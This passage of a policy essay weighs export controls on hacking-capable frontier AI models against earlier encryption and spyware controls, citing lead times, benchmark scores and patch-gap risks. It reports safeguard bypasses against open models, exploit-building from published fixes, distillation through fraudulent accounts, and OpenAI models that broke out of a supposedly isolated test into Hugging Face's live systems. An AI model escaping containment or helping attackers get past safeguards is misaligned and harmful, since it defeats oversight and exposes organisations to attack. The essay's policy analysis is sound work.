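The American government has focused on who uses the strongest models and who can train rivals to them, while the Chinese draft mostly concerns who obtains the technology. A bank in Paris lost access to Fable 5 in June although it had never held a copy. The Chinese rules would not affect a bank that uses a Chinese model online, but the supplier would need permission if the bank wanted to install a restricted model on its own servers.

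These choices suit the way each country's developers distribute their models. American developers mainly sell hosted access to closed models, so the US government can act through the companies that run the servers. Chinese developers have won foreign users with cheap models that anyone can download, and strict limits on downloads would damage that business. Letting foreigners use a restricted model online earns money while keeping the weights under Chinese control.

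The Chinese draft is therefore better designed to protect Chinese technology and data than to prevent hacking. A criminal abroad can still ask a hosted model for an exploit, though the developer may notice. Both governments have also so far let their developers publish model weights, which anyone can use unobserved.

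## How far the earlier record applies to frontier models

Nobody can take back published model weights, just as Phil Zimmermann could not take back PGP. But nothing in the encryption dispute closely resembles a hosted model. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the June 2026 order as a shift "from controlling things to controlling relationships". The closest earlier parallel to a hosted model is spyware, because its buyers depend on the vendor for updates.

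| | Encryption | Intrusion tools | Exploits | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to create | Low: one programmer wrote PGP | A firm's staff and a supply of exploits | About $30,000 in labour | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Cost to copy | Almost nothing | Low, but copies need updates | Almost nothing | Hosted: customers get no copy. Open weights: almost nothing |
| Can the supplier watch and withdraw it? | No | Partly, through updates and support | No | Hosted: yes. Open weights: no |
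| How soon do rivals match it? | Foreign products existed, many of them poor | Rival vendors already existed | Outsiders find roughly 6 to 13% a year | About four to seven months |
| Do defenders need it? | Yes, nearly everyone does | Testers need similar tools, but not spyware | Yes, to prove a flaw and check the repair | Yes, to search code before attackers do |
| The state's place in the market | Codebreaker that gains from weak products | Customer | Main buyer | Tester and customer, with its own uses for the flaws |

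### What it costs to build a rival

Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that training a 2026 frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs three to five billion dollars. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for such models, and all 50 of the top-ranked models come from those two countries. A licensing office would therefore have only a few developers to deal with, whereas cryptographers and exploit writers have always been numerous.

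Matching a leading model costs much less than building it first. According to a 2024 estimate, better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer six months behind the leader needs about 40 per cent less computing to reach the same performance. The expense keeps out criminals, hospitals and most governments, but not Chinese companies that are a few months behind and then publish their models' weights.

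A single leak could also do more damage with a frontier model than with encryption software. The 1990s encryption controls could achieve much of their purpose despite leaks, because the NSA mainly feared widespread use. But a hostile government could use one copy of a capable model, running on its own servers, to attack many organisations at once. In this respect, model weights are more like the stolen NSA exploit behind the WannaCry worm. A patch eventually makes an exploit useless, but a model can still be used to look for new flaws.

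### Why sceptics expect the controls to fail again

Woodward and Rogoyski write that the encryption controls failed because knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source code. That is a little harsh, since the controls did slow the spread of encryption among ordinary users, who took whatever came with their computers. But the controls never stopped determined users such as spies and criminals, who choose their tools, and these are the users that a control on models that can hack has to work against.

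Sceptics also argue that controls hurt defenders, as the 2015 intrusion-software proposal threatened to do and the June order did for 18 days. A defender may need a model that nobody else can switch off. In July 2026 OpenAI tested several of its models with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated environment. The models found a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

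Later that month Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mozilla and others published a joint statement making the same case. They argued that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. Some signatories build open models or sell the chips that run them. The leading closed developers, which have the opposite commercial interest, did not sign. Papadatos, a critic of open model releases quoted by The Next Web, thinks the defensive benefit is overstated because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

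The third objection is that controls send customers to foreign suppliers. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, point out that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic and advertised it as free of borders. The Japanese laboratory Sakana soon promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models made up under 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026.

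Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 well before the order, so the order can only have influenced the advertising. Most of the growth on OpenRouter also came too early to be a reaction to the order, and price is a simpler explanation. Britain's AISI calculated that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The order may have given foreign customers another reason to leave, but nobody has measured how many did.

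Woodward and Rogoyski offer satellite navigation as a precedent. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal for years, until 2000, and then kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, although most European governments were American allies. A country that distrusts American AI can download a Chinese model the same day instead of building its own system, though that model will be some months behind American ones.

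### What a hosted model lets its owner do

Supporters of controls answer that the encryption precedent covers software that people could keep. Every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's servers, where the developer can record it, refuse it, close the account or turn off the model. Anthropic caught the 2025 espionage campaign this way. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer who publishes weights loses these options permanently. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests still helps a little, but people who hold the weights can often reverse that training easily.

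Tests of recent open models support this. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude and chose the tests. But British and American government testers got a similar result with another Chinese model, Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits.

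Monitoring customers also has limits. A model provider can seldom tell from its logs whether a target's owner has agreed to a test, and it is more likely to detect a campaign against 30 organisations than a single careful intruder. Still, it has more information than exploit brokers or 1990s software firms, which learned nothing about what customers did after the sale.

The supporters' other argument is that a delay gives defenders time to find and repair flaws. Fasano and colleagues report that Project Glasswing's participants had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Mozilla alone fixed 271 Firefox flaws found by Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Bobby Holley of Mozilla argued that attackers have long had an advantage because they could spend months looking for one flaw that nobody else would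 notice. If machines make all such flaws easy to find, defenders can find them too and that advantage shrinks. This works only if programmers fix flaws faster than they write new ones.

### How long the lead lasts

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), released a joint assessment on 23 July. Part of the assessment used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. The tester gives the model a flaw to turn into an attack. The model earns credit for intermediate stages, such as crashing the program or gaining control of its memory. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any instructions on the target.

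| | GLM-5.2 (June) | Kimi K3 (July) | Best closed US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Full code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Steps completed in a 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Most of these figures come from the assessment itself (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The closed models' average score comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, and the figure of zero for GLM-5.2 comes from The Decoder.

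Kimi K3 got nearly a third of the marks without producing a complete exploit, so the second row matters more to an attacker than the first. The testers turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have got less from them. The testers called the results preliminary because Kimi K3's hosting arrangements had limited them to a few tests.

Kimi K3 was weak at exploits, but in one of ten attempts it completed the whole network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route in. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems without help once someone had given it initial access. Many organisations have such systems, and their operators could not rely on Kimi K3 being months behind the best closed models.

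AISI had already estimated how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June, matched closed models from four months earlier on short technical tasks and one from almost seven months earlier on simulated networks. Open models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

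AISI warned that these results could not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview had made in April. Open models soon did so, at least in part. In late July the strongest open-weight models had produced no full exploits on ExploitBench, but in August Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues found could build complete exploits without human help. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though still behind the leading closed ones.

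The research group Epoch AI puts GLM-5.3 further behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that its overall score matches those of the leading closed models from six to seven months earlier. If that period is counted back from GLM-5.3's August release, the model was weaker on average than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. The two findings are compatible, because a model can build some complete exploits and still have a lower average. Because their methods differ, comparing them does not show whether the gap widened or narrowed after June.

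Meanwhile, the closed models kept improving. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder simulated network with stronger security and no planned way in. With their safeguards off, OpenAI's two newest models broke into the network in every completed run, while the company's GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If open models stay about half a year behind, one will be able to do the same by around mid-2027.

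### What a few months can buy

Suppose a new closed model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Its developer shares it only with defenders, and attackers get an equally good model *L* months later. Software makers fix *r* flaws a month, and each fix takes *d* months to reach most users. When the attackers catch up, most users are protected from *r* × (*L* − *d*) of the flaws, up to 1,000.

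With 100 fixes a month, a one-month wait for installation and a four-month lead, that is 100 × 3, or 300. The makers have published fixes for another 100 flaws that most users have not installed. They have not touched the remaining 600. The next table gives the number of flaws still open to attack for other rates of repair, with the same one-month wait:

| Flaws fixed each month | Lead of four months | Lead of seven months |
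|---|---|---|
| 50 | 850 | 700 |
| 100 | 700 | 400 |
| 200 | 400 | 0 |

If everyone had received the model on the first day, attackers could have used all 1,000 flaws. The restriction therefore helps in every case here, but very little when repairs are slow. Doubling the repair rate from 100 to 200 helps as much as extending the lead from four months to seven. Governments have more influence over repairs, which they can pay for, than over the progress of a laboratory in Beijing.

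The delay between a fix's publication and its installation has become more dangerous. Working backwards from a published fix to an exploit used to take expertise that few people had. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox patches to Mythos Preview, which built working exploits from eight of them. It also built eight complete exploits from 21 patches to the core of Windows, without access to the source code.

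Open models can now do this too. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's code but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into attacks that could read the files and saved passwords of anyone who opened a malicious page. It succeeded against six recent releases at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, according to the full report, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026). Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, but the change in the code is still visible. In the example, the 100 flaws that makers had fixed but users had not yet patched may be the easiest to attack.

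*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the model's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it. At 100 fixes a month, two weeks allows 50 patches, and if installation takes another month, hardly anyone would be protected by the time the weights were released. Testers can still find an unexpected danger in a model during a short delay, but there isn't time to patch software worldwide.

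The example also leaves out flaws that no favoured defender is looking for, such as those in a hospital's own booking program. Defenders with access also need to know how to use the models well. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits its results partly to better models and partly to its engineers' improved methods for directing them and filtering out false alarms. A smaller organisation would need time to learn those methods.

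In October 2026 researchers disclosed so many critical flaws, including some in the programming language PHP, that people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, took this as a sign that the risks had started to materialise. He also thought the overworked emergency teams showed that the system was working, since more people were now repairing software. Both readings are reasonable, because disclosures show which flaws defenders have found, not which ones attackers have already used.

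### Theft, distillation and false customers

A lead of several months depends on rivals having to do their own work, and stealing the weights would end it at once. The earlier record is discouraging, because Peter Williams took exploit components from a secure network that he was authorised to use, and someone stole the NSA's own tools. Weights are much bulkier than exploits, though. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them, which would fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, while an exploit can fit in an email. A thief would also need expensive hardware to run the model, which would deter a criminal gang more than a government, but a government is the more likely thief. A stolen model also loses its value over time, since open models may match it within half a year.

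Distillation is slower, and it uses only answers the developer has agreed to supply to somebody. Anthropic told a Senate committee that Alibaba had distilled Claude using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges. This is a competitor's accusation, but if the figures are right, each account averaged about 1,160 exchanges. A busy programmer might also reach that number, so to detect the distillation, the developer would have had to notice what connected the accounts.

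It is unclear how much hacking ability models gain through distillation. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at exploits than at other work. That would make sense if closed models' filters had blocked the answers about exploits it could have learned from, but this is only a hypothesis. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 improved through further training on the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. If so, stopping distillation would slow such rivals less than American developers hope.

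Some restricted companies can buy American AI services without using false names. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent in Singapore. The Pentagon lists all three parents as firms with likely ties to the Chinese military, but the sales were legal because the list restricts only the Pentagon's own purchases. Google said its terms forbid distillation, and OpenAI said it serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its rules.

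### Borrowing customer checks from spyware policy

The Atlantic Council compares these subsidiaries with spyware vendors that moved between countries to escape export controls. It proposes that AI resellers and business customers all along the chain disclose who ultimately owns them. Officials would also track executives and owners of restricted companies who move to new firms, screen American investment in offensive AI abroad, and persuade allies to adopt similar rules.

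The comparison of company structures is sound, but spyware reformers mostly want governments to learn more about the firms they buy from. An AI developer would have to learn about the firms it sells to, as a bank does. A spyware vendor may have a few dozen government customers, whereas hundreds of millions of people use commercial AI models. Checking the ownership or employer of every customer would be expensive and intrusive, and most users only want help with ordinary tasks such as essays or spreadsheets.

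The proposal makes more sense for the models with the fewest filters, whose users already have to apply for access. It would make evasion harder there, because setting up 25,000 companies with plausible owners, offices and security staff is much more difficult than opening 25,000 accounts under false names. It would also place a legal duty on Anthropic and OpenAI, which now set their own policies, so a customer that one refused could not simply go to the other.

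Ownership checks would not catch an honest-looking company whose employee misuses the model, and they would slow down small foreign defenders without lawyers to fill in the forms. They also do not affect anyone who downloads open weights, which are the obvious alternative for an attacker who is content with last winter's capabilities.

### An agency with the power to refuse

Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a stronger measure in June 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. His essay endorsed compulsory FDA-style testing before release, with government power to block unsafe models, which they say reversed Anthropic's long-standing position. They add that China already requires a security assessment before a public launch, and that more than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. Chinese developers kept up a fast pace under that system. But the system is partly one of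 political censorship, so their pace is weak evidence of how long a serious test of hacking ability would take.

The encryption cases give good reason to put such a power in a statute, because the *Bernstein* panel's objections to unchecked official discretion would also apply to the June order. Congress could require an agency to publish its criteria, compare each model with what rivals already offer, decide by a fixed date and report how often it refuses. A developer could then appeal the decision. Congress could also keep the decision away from the NSA, which has a conflict of interest.

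The length of a review would be a problem. The Commerce Department once had 120 days to decide on an ordinary export licence, which is about the same as the four months at the low end of AISI's estimate of the American lead. If nobody could use a model during the review, defenders would lose most of their head start. They would lose much less if the agency let them start searching for flaws on the first day and restricted only the general release. The FDA's drug approval process is a poor model for this because giving a new drug to some patients early does not protect the others, whereas giving defenders a model early can help protect everyone else.

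Fixed criteria might also make it harder for officials to extract political favours, which they can try to do even without such an agency. Opponents also object on commercial grounds. A long review would be harder on a start-up than on Anthropic, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that Anthropic and OpenAI were lobbying in July over Chinese open-weight models, which compete with their own. The Little Tech Association, writing on behalf of 179 founders and companies, asked the government to base safeguards on a model's capabilities, its users and how they deploy it, rather than on whether its developer has published the weights.

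An American agency would also have no power to stop a release in Beijing. It could ban American companies from hosting or using a model such as GLM-5.2, but criminals would keep their copies, and Hugging Face would have had to defend itself with something else.
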